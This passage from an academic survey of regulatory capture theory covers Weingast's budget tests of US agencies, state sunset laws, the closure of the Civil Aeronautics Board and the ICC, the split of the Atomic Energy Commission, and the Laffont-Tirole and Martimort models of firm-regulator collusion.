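Weingast dealt with this problem by looking at how Congress divided each agency's budget. His reasoning depended on how American courts review agencies. Judges let an agency's decision stand if it rests on "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept, even when the evidence on the other side is stronger. Organised groups submit such evidence, and unorganised groups usually do not.

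If an electricity company files documents showing a cost of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a commission that approves 10 cents can defend its decision in court with the company's own file. A commission that suspects the true cost is 8 cents has to pay accountants to build a case that will survive an appeal. Legislators who want an agency to protect unorganised consumers must therefore fund its research and analysis, while those who want it to depend on organised groups can underfund that work and fund everything else generously. Enforcement funding is weaker evidence of whom legislators want the agency to serve, since a cartel also needs someone to enforce its rules.

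This gave Weingast a way to distinguish three hypotheses. If producers designed the agency as a cartel manager, spending on analysis should lag behind other spending from the start. If the life-cycle theory is right, funding for analysis should be adequate at first and then steadily decline. If his political cycles model is right, analysis should be well funded whenever unorganised groups are politically active, including late in an agency's life. He chose agencies that were new or had recently gone through a revival, because Congress tends to adjust budgets in small steps once it has set a base.

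| Agency and fiscal years | Budget line of interest | Average yearly increase | Comparison line | Average yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1974 to 1976 | Hazard analysis and remedy | 1% | Compliance and enforcement | 4% |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration, 1972 to 1975 | Standards development | 28% | Compliance and enforcement | 48% |
| Federal Trade Commission, 1966 to 1970 | Antitrust | 2% | Deceptive practices | 13% |
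| Federal Trade Commission, 1972 to 1976 | Antitrust | 27% | Consumer protection | 15% |
| Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, 1972 to 1976 | Standards development | 41% | Licensing | 45% |
| Food and Drug Administration, 1958 to 1962 | Medical evaluation | 20% | Inspections | 21% |
| Food and Drug Administration, 1963 to 1967 | Medical evaluation | 69% | Inspections | 17% |

The Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for 44% more a year for analysis and received 1%, well below inflation. The cartel hypothesis predicts this, but Weingast argued that his model does too, because consumer groups were organised enough to take part and Congress could leave the commission to depend on both industry and consumer groups. The budget was consistent with both explanations, so he turned to other evidence. By July 1976 the commission had granted six of the 16 petitions from industry and three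 of the 11 from consumer groups, which gave industry a slight advantage but not control.

In an earlier case, the bicycle manufacturers' trade association wrote a set of safety standards and hid in them design rules meant to limit imports. Because it lacked analysts, the commission proposed the standards without noticing these rules. It withdrew the standards for further study only after organised cyclists protested.

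At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the beneficiaries were also organised, in trade unions. Congress put the agency in the Labor Department, which was known for supporting unions, but gave it a slow procedure for writing rules. The agency produced four new safety standards in its first four years. Between 1972 and 1975, the share of its budget spent on enforcement rose from 67% to 81%, while the share spent on developing standards fell from 6% to 5%. Inspectors had little training at first, and 22 of the agency's 4,400 standards accounted for 42% of the violations they recorded in fiscal year 1973. Weingast read this as a compromise between unions and employers, and therefore as support for his model.

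Both agencies are weak tests of the life-cycle theory. They were only a few years old, and the product safety commission had issued just two standards under its founding act in four years, for swimming pool slides and architectural glass. The theory predicts that a young agency will serve the people who campaigned for it, but these agencies had produced few benefits for anyone.

The Federal Trade Commission is a more serious challenge to the theory because it was more than fifty years old when it changed. In the 1960s it spent much of its effort on fur and textile labels and on protecting small businesses from competition. In 1969 a group working with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published a harshly critical report on the commission, and the American Bar Association followed with another. President Nixon then appointed activist chairmen, who reorganised it.

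Antitrust fell from 48% of the commission's spending in 1965 to 32% in 1970. From 1972 to 1976 the commission asked for 16% more antitrust money each year and Congress gave it 27% more, so the antitrust budget nearly tripled. Labelling work fell from 11% of resources in 1969 to less than 1% in 1975. The commission accepted 511 voluntary promises of good behaviour from firms in 1969 and only one in 1974.

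A theory in which agencies only age cannot explain this revival, but Bernstein had allowed that a new law could restart the cycle. The evidence therefore counts more against the version Weingast set out to test, in which a captured agency stays captured, than against Bernstein's original. It still counts somewhat against Bernstein's version, because the revival owed more to public criticism and new chairmen than to a new statute.

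The budget figures also combine spending on antitrust cases that promote competition with spending on cases that protect small firms from it. Weingast acknowledged that, without a breakdown of cases, he could not rule out that the extra money went to protecting small firms.

Environmental groups became a political force in the nuclear industry in the late 1960s, after years in which Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission had mainly promoted nuclear power. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 10.5 months in 1966 to 37.7 months in 1970. Congress increased licensing funds from about $141,000 per pending case in 1972 to $256,000 in 1976, but the backlog remained. Utilities ordered 36 reactors in 1973 and one in 1976.

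Weingast gave more weight to what Congress had not done. After a court ruled in 1971 that each new plant needed an environmental impact statement, Congress could have exempted plants already under review or resumed its subsidies, but it did neither to any significant extent. He concluded that Congress had stopped siding with the industry. This is plausible, but the detailed budget figures begin only in 1972, so he could not compare them with figures from before the environmentalists arrived. He also set the life-cycle theory aside for this agency, because the government itself had created the industry and no reform movement had demanded that it be regulated.

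The Food and Drug Administration was the one case Weingast thought his model could not explain, even though its budget matched the model almost perfectly. After thalidomide, a drug sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring firms to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Medical evaluation, the part of the agency that reviews drugs, grew from 5% of the agency's budget in 1962 to 19% in 1968. Weingast reasoned that Congress had given the agency the means to act for consumers independently of the drug companies.

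Nearly all the studies of the law's effects, however, found that fewer new drugs reached the market. Most concluded that consumers were worse off overall, even though the agency kept some unsafe drugs away from them. Nor had anyone shown that the drug companies gained. Weingast noted that most of the studies had methodological problems but thought that together they were compelling. If they were right, a budget can show what legislators were willing to pay for without showing who benefited. He suggested that Congress may not have known how its rules would work in practice and got a result it did not intend. In that case, one could find out its aims by following the changes it made to the law after 1968.

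## Sunset laws, abolished agencies and split agencies, 1974 to 1995

American lawmakers had already begun to act on the suspicion that agencies decay while Zellner and Weingast were testing it. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and two years later Colorado passed the first state sunset law, which ends an agency on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Congress later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, and then the ICC. All of these were practical trials of the life-cycle theory, because if regulators get worse with age, replacing them or reviewing them on a schedule should help.

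### How a sunset review works

Before any sunset law passed, William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission before he joined the Supreme Court, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that every agency be abolished within ten years of its creation. He warned that industries would otherwise capture their regulators. Roosevelt laughed and did nothing, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry 2002), a history written for Congress. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, developed the idea in the 1970s because it was frustrated with its attempts to reform the state's regulators.

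The Colorado legislators' worry differed slightly from Douglas's. *C.R.S. Section 24-34-104*, the statute that governs the reviews, begins with the finding that regulatory agencies "tend to become unnecessarily restrictive". This finding is closer to Downs's account of accumulating rules than to Bernstein's passive old agency, and it does not cover an agency that has stopped enforcing its rules.

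The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process* (2026) describes how a review now works:

1. The legislature gives each agency an end date, at most ten years away for a new agency and 15 for one that it renews.
2. A state office that specialises in regulatory policy evaluates the agency. By 15 October of the year before the end date, it recommends whether the agency should continue and how the law should change.
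3. The legislature's lawyers turn the recommendations into a draft bill, which may deal with only one agency.
4. A legislative committee holds a public hearing. If the reviewing office wants the agency to continue, it has to demonstrate a public need for it.
5. The committee introduces a bill to renew or change the agency, or does nothing and lets the date arrive.
6. Both chambers treat the bill like any other and may amend it. If no bill passes, the agency has one more year to wind up its affairs.

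An agency founded in 2026 with the longest permitted term would reach its end date in 2036. The evaluators would report by October 2035, and a committee would hear testimony before the legislature decided. The process applies mainly to boards that license professions and occupations. It generally exempts the main departments of government and basic functions such as tax collection.

Under a sunset law, an agency closes on a fixed date unless a majority votes to keep it. Normally an agency survives until a majority votes to abolish it, so an industry that likes its regulator only has to prevent that vote. In Weingast's model, one committee steers an existing agency, and a fixed date obliges the other legislators to review it. But legislators in the model prefer a lenient agency to none, so sunset laws would close few captured agencies.

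### Adoption and repeal

Four states passed sunset laws in 1976 and 19 more in 1977, and the total reached 36 in 1981, according to Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) reported that a third of the adopting states had acted to extend their laws to more agencies. In 1978 the US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill requiring Congress to review most federal programmes at least once every ten years. The bill never became law, and interest faded in the 1980s as Congress turned its attention to budget deficits.

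The states most likely to adopt sunset laws had less professional legislatures, little party conflict and large administrations. Daniels infers from this that the laws appealed most to legislatures that needed help supervising agencies. Those legislatures were also the least able to carry out the reviews. By 1990, 12 of the 36 adopting states had stopped using the laws. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, surveyed the adopting states and found that those 12 gave up because reviews took too much money and time, vested interests lobbied intensively, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies closed than people had expected. All of them except Illinois had little capacity for this kind of evaluation, and many had part-time legislators with little professional staff.

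Colorado had a better experience, although March's *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981* (1982) described the first five years as trial and error that eventually became cost-effective. By 1989 the legislature had re-evaluated virtually every surviving state regulatory agency at least twice, according to Woodard and Howe's *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina repealed its law in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes. In 2002 McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active sunset laws, at least 13 that had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs, and 13 that had never passed one. The remaining six had mostly replaced the automatic end date with some other form of review.

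### What the reviews achieved

The clearest measure of the reviews is the number of agencies that ended, although the available counts cover different periods and may use different definitions:

| Where | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All sunset states | 1976 to 1982 | 271 boards and agencies ended |
| All sunset states | 1976 to January 1989 | 325 ended |
| Florida | 1978 to about 1990 | 90 ended, 104 new ones created |
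| Illinois | Before it dropped its law | 50 ended |
| Texas | 1977 to 2025 | 603 reviews; 42 agencies and programmes ended outright, 54 ended with their work moved or merged |

If the two national counts are comparable, the pace fell from about 45 closures a year to about eight. Kearney wrote that the process had removed "nonfunctional, redundant, or unnecessary entities". Few people defend such bodies, so they are easier to close than a captured agency with its industry's support. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggested that agencies with more influence and support from their constituents could easily resist change.

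Texas has one of the most successful programmes. Its Sunset Advisory Commission reviews agencies and proposes changes to the legislature. According to figures in the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, roughly one review in six has closed an agency or programme, and one review in 14 has done so without moving the work elsewhere. In 2025 the reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission often took a passive role in critical functions, which fits Bernstein's description of an agency in old age. The legislature let the Lottery Commission lapse but moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department.

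Most of the effect in Texas comes from changes to agencies that survive. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations to it. In one case, reviewers found the state regulating alcohol under laws that had hardly changed since 1935, and the resulting reform cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. This is good evidence that a scheduled review can clear out accumulated rules. By its own estimate, the commission has returned $17 in savings and revenue for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985, though in 2001 it put the figure at $42.50. Neither figure measures whether agencies became less favourable to their industries. In 1993 the legislature came close to abolishing the commission.

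In 2025, Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt made a much larger claim, associating sunset laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years, based on about 60 years of state data. Quandt's summary, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that the average effect is meaningfully smaller when the comparison excludes poorly matched states. An effect as large as 27% is also hard to believe for laws that mostly reviewed licensing boards. The finding that gains tapered off about five years after adoption is more plausible. Quandt suggests that the first reviews cleared a backlog and that agencies then learned how to survive the process.

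Another comparison of all fifty states, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. This result is little help in judging capture, because less regulation would please both people worried about excessive restriction and industries that want their own rules weakened.

### Who takes part in the reviews

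Critics of sunset laws object that each review gives organised industries another chance to lobby. A sunset date makes it easier for consumers to take part, because they need to follow only one hearing instead of hundreds, but it doesn't change the imbalance in stakes. In the electricity example, a household that loses $20 a year to an overcharge has $200 at stake in a ten-year renewal, while the company has $200 million.

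Kearney's survey supports the objection, since officials in states that gave up on sunset reviews complained of both heavy lobbying and low citizen participation. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which advocates smaller government, argues that special interests have used the state's sunset process to expand government, because legislators treat sunset bills as must-pass. Anyone who wants an unrelated favour can try to attach it to a bill that renews an important agency. Colorado limits this kind of bargaining by allowing each bill to cover only one agency. These are judgments by officials and advocates, though, and counts of the witnesses at hearings and of what they won would be better evidence.

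A sunset law can end regulation that suits established firms if legislators apply the burden of proof seriously. When Florida reviewed its trucking regulation, which controlled who could enter the business and what they charged, a legislative committee required supporters of the controls to show that the public would suffer without them. The committee concluded that they had failed to do so, and Florida ended the controls in 1980.

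McMurtry cites a 1992 survey in which the states satisfied with their reviews had shifted attention from licensing boards to major agencies, committed enough staff to thorough evaluation, and stopped treating closure as the main goal. The threat of closure still gave the reviews weight, even where legislatures seldom carried it out.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board dismantles its own controls

The Civil Aeronautics Board licensed no new major airlines between its creation in 1938 and 1976, and in the early 1970s it refused to consider applications for new routes. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Elizabeth Bailey, an economist who served on the board during the reforms, describes how this changed.

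The pressure on the Civil Aeronautics Board began outside it, with hearings that Senator Edward Kennedy held in 1975 on whether its fares were too high. A passenger paid $41.67 to fly 399 miles from Boston to Washington, but $18.75 to fly 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles on Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California and so escaped the board's control. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, carrying about 95 passengers per flight. American Airlines put 121 seats in the same aircraft and filled 55%, carrying about 67. Neither bad weather nor differences in traffic explained the difference in fares. The airlines' own trade association could account for only about $6 of the $20 to $30 difference on most routes.

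The board's own leaders then began to remove the controls. In 1976, under its chairman John Robson, the board asked Congress to free air cargo from economic regulation, and Congress did so the next year. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written the leading treatise on regulation, became chairman in 1977. Under Kahn, the board made it easier for airlines to sell discounted seats and moved to open routes at underused airports, such as Newark and Chicago's Midway, to any airline. It chose reforms that could benefit both passengers and airlines, so that Congress would feel safe passing a broader law. Kahn had meant to go slowly, but he later recalled in *The Theory and Application of Regulation* (1986) that partial deregulation had "created more problems than it solved".

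President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978 (Library of Congress, 2022). The act removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in stages, which the GAO, the congressional audit office, described in 1980. Most of the board's control over domestic routes ended on 31 December 1981, and its control over domestic fares ended on 1 January 1983. The *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* (U.S. Congress, 1984) moved some of its remaining functions to the Secretary of Transportation shortly before the board closed on 1 January 1985. Bailey cites an estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30% lower than the board's formula would have set them, saving passengers roughly $28 billion that year.

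Levine (1981) argued in *Revisionism Revised?* that these events were strong evidence against capture theory. The airlines were rich and well organised, and they fought deregulation strenuously, yet their regulator, after some initial resistance, campaigned for it and supported its own closure. Theories in which officials seek power and larger budgets cannot easily explain this either. Levine's simpler explanation was that Congress had tried to serve the public in 1938 but misunderstood how airline competition worked, and corrected its mistake once scholars and the experience of California and Texas had exposed it.

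One objection is that Kahn and some of his aides were unusual officials, because they were academics with secure jobs to return to. Levine replied that capture theories should apply to unusual people too, since they predict that an agency's circumstances will either constrain its leaders or determine who gets chosen. He added that Robson and Kahn's successor, Marvin Cohen, were practising lawyers with fairly typical backgrounds, and that the career staff had started out sceptical but changed their minds. Levine was not a neutral witness, since he had been a senior member of the board's staff under Kahn, but the airlines' opposition to the act and the board's support for it are matters of public record.

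The case disproves the claim that an old agency cannot reform, since the board was nearly 40 years old when it changed course. It began to reform before Congress passed a new law and lost powers as a result, the reverse of the renewal that Bernstein had expected. The case is consistent with the weaker claim that an old agency rarely reforms unless outsiders push it. Presidents Ford and Carter supported the reform, Kennedy's hearings made the board's record a public issue, and Kahn came from outside the board. Weingast's political cycles model fits this sequence fairly well, since politicians turned the agency towards consumers once the issue had become visible.

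### The long closure of the Interstate Commerce Commission

The ICC followed a similar path at more than twice the age. In 1976 Congress let it exempt certain kinds of rail traffic from regulation, but the commission did not use this power at first. *Sunsetting the ICC* (Stone and Landry 2004) shows that this changed when Carter began appointing commissioners who favoured deregulation. In 1978 the commission allowed railroads to sign contracts with individual customers at negotiated rates. It also began to approve nearly every application to enter trucking, including some from applicants whose cheques for the processing fee bounced. The deregulation acts of 1980 partly put into law what the commission had already done.

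The career staff did not lead deregulation. Many of them still favoured regulation, and the new commissioners often overruled them. President Reagan then appointed Reese Taylor, a supporter of regulation, as chairman, apparently to repay the Teamsters union for its support. The commissioners who favoured deregulation resigned and Taylor fired staff who shared their views, but Reagan's other appointees outvoted him on many decisions. Courts also slowed deregulation, as when a federal appeals court in 1984 partly blocked the commission's plan to stop regulating boxcar traffic. The commission's direction depended much more on whom presidents appointed than on its age.

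By fiscal year 1989 the commission had 699 employees, down from 2,113 in 1976. Members of both parties proposed closing it, but many railroads, truckers and shippers objected. A bill to close it lost by only 15 votes in the House in 1993. The commission lasted partly because members of Congress could refer constituents' complaints to it and appear to be doing something. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, the argument turned from whether to close the commission to who should get its remaining powers. President Clinton signed the closing act on 29 December 1995, 43 years after Huntington called for the commission's abolition.

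The Interstate Commerce Commission's successor, the Surface Transportation Board, opened on 2 January 1996 with the same chairman, two other members, building and telephone numbers. Title 49 of the U.S. Code provided that sitting commissioners would serve out their terms on the new board. Almost half the staff moved to the Federal Highway Administration to oversee trucking. One member, Gus Owen, told Stone or Landry that the commission's closure was only a perception and that "Congress needed a trophy".

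The closure came too late to test whether abolishing an agency cures capture. By the early 1980s, well before it closed, the commission had lost most of the powers that protected railroads and truckers from competition. Closing it also did not break up the relationships between regulators and railroads, because the same people went on overseeing the industry. The railroads had asked Congress to transfer all the commission's powers intact to the Department of Transportation.

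Alfred Kahn opposed closing the ICC. He had come to see the closing of his own board as largely symbolic, a way to convince the public that the government was serious, and he thought the board would have handled the change to open competition better than the Department of Transportation had. He wanted the ICC kept at least to protect shippers who depended on a single railroad. This is a serious argument against abolition as a general remedy, because some monopoly power usually remains after most of the regulation has gone, and the department that inherits the problem may care less or know less about it.

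### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission had a different problem from the airline and railroad regulators. From 1954 Congress expected it both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's accidents. Its safety staff had their own director, but he answered to the same five commissioners who were trying to get more reactors built. Carrigan found similarly incompatible aims at the Minerals Management Service.

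The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between two agencies. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and nuclear weapons, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, took over licensing and safety. The safety staff moved there with their pending cases, and the first chairman, William Anders, had been a member of the old commission.

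On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a panel, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. The panel concluded that the new commission retained some of the old promotional outlook and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator under the president. Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more authority. The commission paused licensing and imposed many new safety requirements on existing plants.

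This outcome fits poorly with a theory based on an agency's age. The regulator was four years old at the time of the accident and, according to the theory, should have been in its crusading youth, yet Kemeny's panel criticised it in terms that Bernstein had used for old commissions. Its staff had been dealing with the same utilities and reactor manufacturers for years. The split gave the regulator a clearer purpose but did not replace its staff or end those relationships.

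The split may still have helped, since nobody can know how strict the old commission would have been. Other changes happened at the same time. Environmental groups were already pressing for stricter licensing, and reactor orders were collapsing, so the new commission had fewer new projects on which it could be lenient. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had long championed nuclear power. In Weingast's model, losing a friendly committee could matter at least as much as reorganising the agency.

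## Martimort's model of capture as a repeated bargain, 1999

Working relationships between regulators and firms survived both the closure of the ICC and the split of the Atomic Energy Commission. Martimort modeled those relationships, whereas Bernstein, Huntington and Weingast had explained decline mainly by the politics around an agency. His model filled a gap in earlier economic work, which had assumed that a firm and a regulator could make a secret deal and rely on each other to keep it.

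### A single deal

The earlier models describe one deal on one occasion. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole analysed a supervisor who learns something about a worker, hides it from the owner of the business and shares in what the worker gains. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, where the supervisor is an agency, the worker is a firm and the owner is Congress. Events happen in this order:

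1. The firm knows whether its technology is good or poor. The regulator finds out with some probability and otherwise learns nothing.
2. Congress announces what it will pay the firm and the regulator. The payments can depend on the firm's final cost, its output and the regulator's report.
3. The firm and the regulator can sign a side-contract.
4. The regulator reports to Congress. A regulator with evidence can present it or claim to have found nothing, but cannot forge evidence.
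5. The firm decides how hard to work at cutting its costs, and Congress pays what it announced.

Congress sees a firm's final cost but not the effort behind it, so it cannot tell a firm with good technology that made little effort from one with poor technology that worked hard.

A hypothetical electricity company illustrates what the firm can gain. It sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year, so saving one cent per kilowatt-hour is worth $10 million. Without any effort by its managers, each kilowatt-hour costs 12 cents to supply with good technology and 14 cents with poor technology. The managers value the total effort needed to save one cent at $1.25 million, two cents at $5 million, three cents at $11.25 million and four cents at $20 million. The effort needed to save a fifth cent would be worth more than the $10 million saved, so Congress would like the company to save four cents whichever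 technology it has. Congress covers the cost of supply and pays the managers for their effort.

A company with good technology can then profit by posing as one with poor technology. It reaches a cost of 10 cents by saving two cents instead of four, but collects the $20 million that Congress pays for four cents of effort. Its actual effort was worth $5 million, so it gains $15 million. If the regulator has discovered that the technology is good, an honest report would wipe out this gain, so the regulator's silence is worth $15 million to the company.

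Laffont and Tirole assume that giving the regulator a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is some positive number. If λ is 0.25, the company can turn its $15 million into at most $12 million for the regulator. Congress therefore has to pay a regulator who reports good technology at least $12 million more than one who reports nothing. In general,

reward for an honest report = stake ÷ (1 + λ)

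Congress can lower this reward by asking less of companies that appear to have poor technology. If it asks them for three cents of savings, a company with good technology that poses as one of them collects $11.25 million for effort that costs it $1.25 million. The stake falls to $10 million and the reward to $8 million. The drawback is that companies that really have poor technology no longer produce a fourth cent of savings. That cent would have been worth $10 million and cost $8.75 million in effort, so the net loss is only $1.25 million.

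How much Congress should weaken cost-cutting depends on the odds of each technology and of the regulator discovering the truth. Suppose that good and poor technology are equally likely, that the regulator discovers the truth half the time, and that each dollar of public money costs the economy an extra 30 cents to raise, roughly the figure that Laffont and Tirole give for the United States. When the regulator learns nothing, the best target for a company claiming poor technology is about 3.5 cents if companies cannot influence regulators, and about 3.2 cents if they can. No side payment occurs in either case, because Congress outbids the company. Capture still does damage, because Congress has to pay the regulator to be honest and accepts weaker cost-cutting to reduce that payment.

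The model also offers an answer to Posner's question of why the regulated industry is the group that wins over the agency. The regulator's only discretion is to keep Congress uninformed, which raises the price customers pay. Customers want the truth reported, so they have no reason to pay for silence. Silence does benefit an environmental group that wants less output because output causes pollution. In one version of the model, better organised environmentalists increase the company's profit, because both benefit when Congress knows less.

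All of this depends on λ, whose value Laffont and Tirole set from outside the model. They give reasons why it should be positive: the parties risk prosecution, an official would rather have cash than entertainment of the same value, accepting favours goes against an official's sense of public service, and a group has to organise itself before it can pay anyone. They also let the firm and the regulator sign a side-contract as if a court would enforce it. λ stays constant over an agency's life, so the model cannot explain why age would matter. One footnote comes close to the missing element. It considers a regulator who threatens to hide information unless customers pay, and dismisses the threat as empty unless the regulator can build a reputation for carrying out such threats.

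### Repeated dealings in place of a contract

Martimort derives transaction costs of this kind from the repeated relationship between a firm and a regulator. The transaction cost of collusion is the part of the stake that they cannot turn into a credible reward. The following illustration is far simpler than Martimort's model but shows where such a cost can come from.

Each year the regulator finds something worth hiding with probability p, and hiding it is worth S to the company. The regulator keeps quiet first and the company pays an amount b afterwards. As in the earlier electricity example, a company that withholds the payment saves it today but loses its later profits, here S − b each time there is another finding. With a discount factor of δ, those later profits are worth δp(S − b)/(1 − δ) today, so the company pays only if

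b ≤ δp(S − b)/(1 − δ)

Solving for b gives the largest payment that a regulator can believe in:

b = kS, where k = δp/(1 − δ + δp)

For example, with a stake of 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a finding every other year on average, a company that promises 90 keeps only 10 on each finding. These later profits are worth 45 today, less than the 90 it saves by not paying, so it will break the promise. If it promises 70, it keeps 30 each time, the later profits are worth 135, and it will pay. The largest promise it will keep is about 82. The remaining 18 is the transaction cost, which the company cannot credibly hand over because it would then have too little to lose by cheating.

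| Discount factor | Chance of a finding each year | Largest credible payment on a stake of 100 | Equivalent value of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 88 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 82 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 47 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33 | 2.00 |

The last column translates the result into Laffont and Tirole's terms. Their regulator can receive at most S/(1 + λ), and the regulator in this example at most kS, so λ equals (1 − δ)/(δp). It is larger when the company is less patient or when findings, which give the two sides something to trade, are rarer. Legislators can influence some of these quantities. In Martimort's model, too, the transaction costs depend on the details of the regulatory institutions.

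In Laffont and Tirole's model, the chance of a finding depends on the agency's budget for investigation, which Weingast treated as a sign of independence. In the repeated bargain, a regulator who finds more can also sell silence more often, and the company has more to lose by cheating. Raising the chance of a finding from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the largest credible payment from 82 to 88. This effect is small compared with the benefit of better information, but it means that an expert agency also needs stronger protection against capture.

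If the company pays in advance, the regulator's patience matters, because the regulator could take the money, report the finding anyway and collect the legislature's reward too. The calculation has the same form. With a stake of 100 and a finding every other year, the legislature has to offer 82 for honesty if the regulator's discount factor is 0.9, and 33 if it is 0.5. The two sides can choose whether payment comes before or after, so the more patient one will usually be the one who has to be trusted. If a company with a discount factor of 0.9 deals with an official who cares little about the future, it can pay afterwards, and the legislature still has to offer 82. An impatient official is therefore a weak safeguard, provided that later officials will hear if the company breaks its promise.

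*A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, offers a rival explanation for the same cost. It considers a supervisor whose information is soft, meaning that nobody can prove it. A risk-neutral supervisor could take over the profits of the whole arrangement and would then have every reason to use the information well, but a risk-averse one needs some insurance, which weakens that incentive. The best contract matches the one from a simple model with provable information and an assumed transaction cost.

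Both explanations can therefore justify the same contract at a single moment, but a dislike of risk gives no particular reason for the cost to change as an agency gets older. In the repeated bargain, the cost depends on what the two sides expect from each other in later years, and the legislature can change those expectations by deciding now what the agency will be able to do later.

### How later rules protect earlier years

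Suppose the legislature writes a charter that sets the stake at 100 in the agency's first year and 50 in every later year. In the later years, the company can credibly pay at most 82% of 50, or 41. Its limit is also 41 in the first year, even though the stake that year is 100.

The company's promise rests entirely on what it would lose later by breaking it. When payments in later years are at their ceiling, the company will be indifferent between paying and cheating at the next finding. Cheating then would bring it the whole stake of 50, so staying on good terms must also be worth 50. Allowing for the wait until the next finding, that is worth 41 today. The size of the first year's stake doesn't affect this figure, so the legislature can secure an honest report on a finding worth 100 with a reward of 41.

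This protection depends on the legislature continuing to reward honest reports. If it paid only 20 for them in later years, the company could buy silence for about 20 and keep about 30 of each stake of 50. Those later profits would be worth 135 in the first year, so the company could credibly promise the entire 100.

Cutting the stake in one year lowers the ceiling in every earlier year. Cutting the second year's stake by 10 lowers the first year's ceiling by 4.5. Cutting the third year's stake by 10 lowers the second year's ceiling by 4.5 and the first year's by about 2. Cutting the first year's stake has no such effect because no year comes before it. If a cut harms the public equally at any age, the legislature should leave a new agency's discretion intact and narrow it progressively as the agency ages.

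The table below gives the best schedule, assuming that the company's discount factor is 0.9, there is a finding every other year on average, and the legislature pays a reward equal to the ceiling for each finding that the regulator reports. Cutting a year's stake makes regulation less efficient. The loss is almost zero for the first unit cut and rises steadily to half a unit for the fortieth.

| Year of the agency's life | Stake, legislature's discount factor 0.9 | Largest credible payment | Stake, legislature's discount factor 0.6 |
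|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 61 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 48 |
| 4 | 65 | 51 | 31 |
| Long run | 60 | 49 | 0 |

When the legislature is as patient as the company, the stake falls quickly at first and then levels off at 60. In the first year, when the agency has its full discretion, an honest report costs the legislature 61 instead of 82. The agency's rules tighten with age even though the industry, the officials and the public mood stay the same, so this life cycle results entirely from the legislature's planning.

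A legislature can reduce a stake by weakening the company's reward for cutting costs, as in the electricity example, among other ways. Laffont and Tirole also consider a company that serves two groups of customers, where Congress doesn't know which group is cheaper to serve. If prices followed costs, the more expensive group could gain by paying the company to misreport. When the difference in cost is small, the best rule in their model is a single price, which leaves nothing to gain from a false report. Posner had treated below-cost service as evidence that regulators sometimes favour customers over firms. In this model, a uniform price that makes one group subsidise the other can also be a precaution against a hidden deal.

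The most extreme rule is to refuse to deal with any company that claims poor technology. A company with good technology then has no reason to pretend, and the regulator's report no longer matters. In Laffont and Tirole's analysis, this option becomes more attractive as interest groups find it easier to influence the regulator. But it means going without supply whenever the technology really is poor, so it is unsuitable for essential services such as electricity.

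### The legislature's own patience

Martimort finds that the course of regulation and the point at which it settles depend on the time preferences of the political principal as well as those of the firm and the regulator. The table's last column shows one way the principal's patience can matter. Rigid rules save money early, because the legislature can offer smaller rewards for honesty, but they make regulation less efficient later. A legislature that cares little about the future accepts this trade-off. With a discount factor of 0.6, it cuts the stake to 48 in the third year and to zero by the eighth. A legislature with a discount factor of 0.95 would settle at a stake of 64, slightly above the 60 of a legislature that is only as patient as the company.

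These figures assume that the legislature sticks to its charter, but it will be tempted not to. The cut from 100 to 65 is meant to protect the first three years, so by the fourth year it has served its purpose. A legislature that reconsidered at that point would do better to restore the full stake and promise a new series of cuts starting the following year. If the company expects the legislature to do this every year, it expects the stake to stay at 100 permanently. The ceiling is then 82 from the beginning, and the charter gives no protection.

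A patient legislature therefore wants milder rules, because it cares about the inefficiency that strict ones will cause. It is also more likely to keep the rules it has written, because it cares about being believed in future. An impatient legislature would write a stricter charter but be more likely to reopen it. Which effect dominates depends on how hard the charter is to amend. Impatience leads to more rigid regulation in the agency's old age if amendment is very difficult, but leaves the agency with wide discretion and little protection if amendment is easy.

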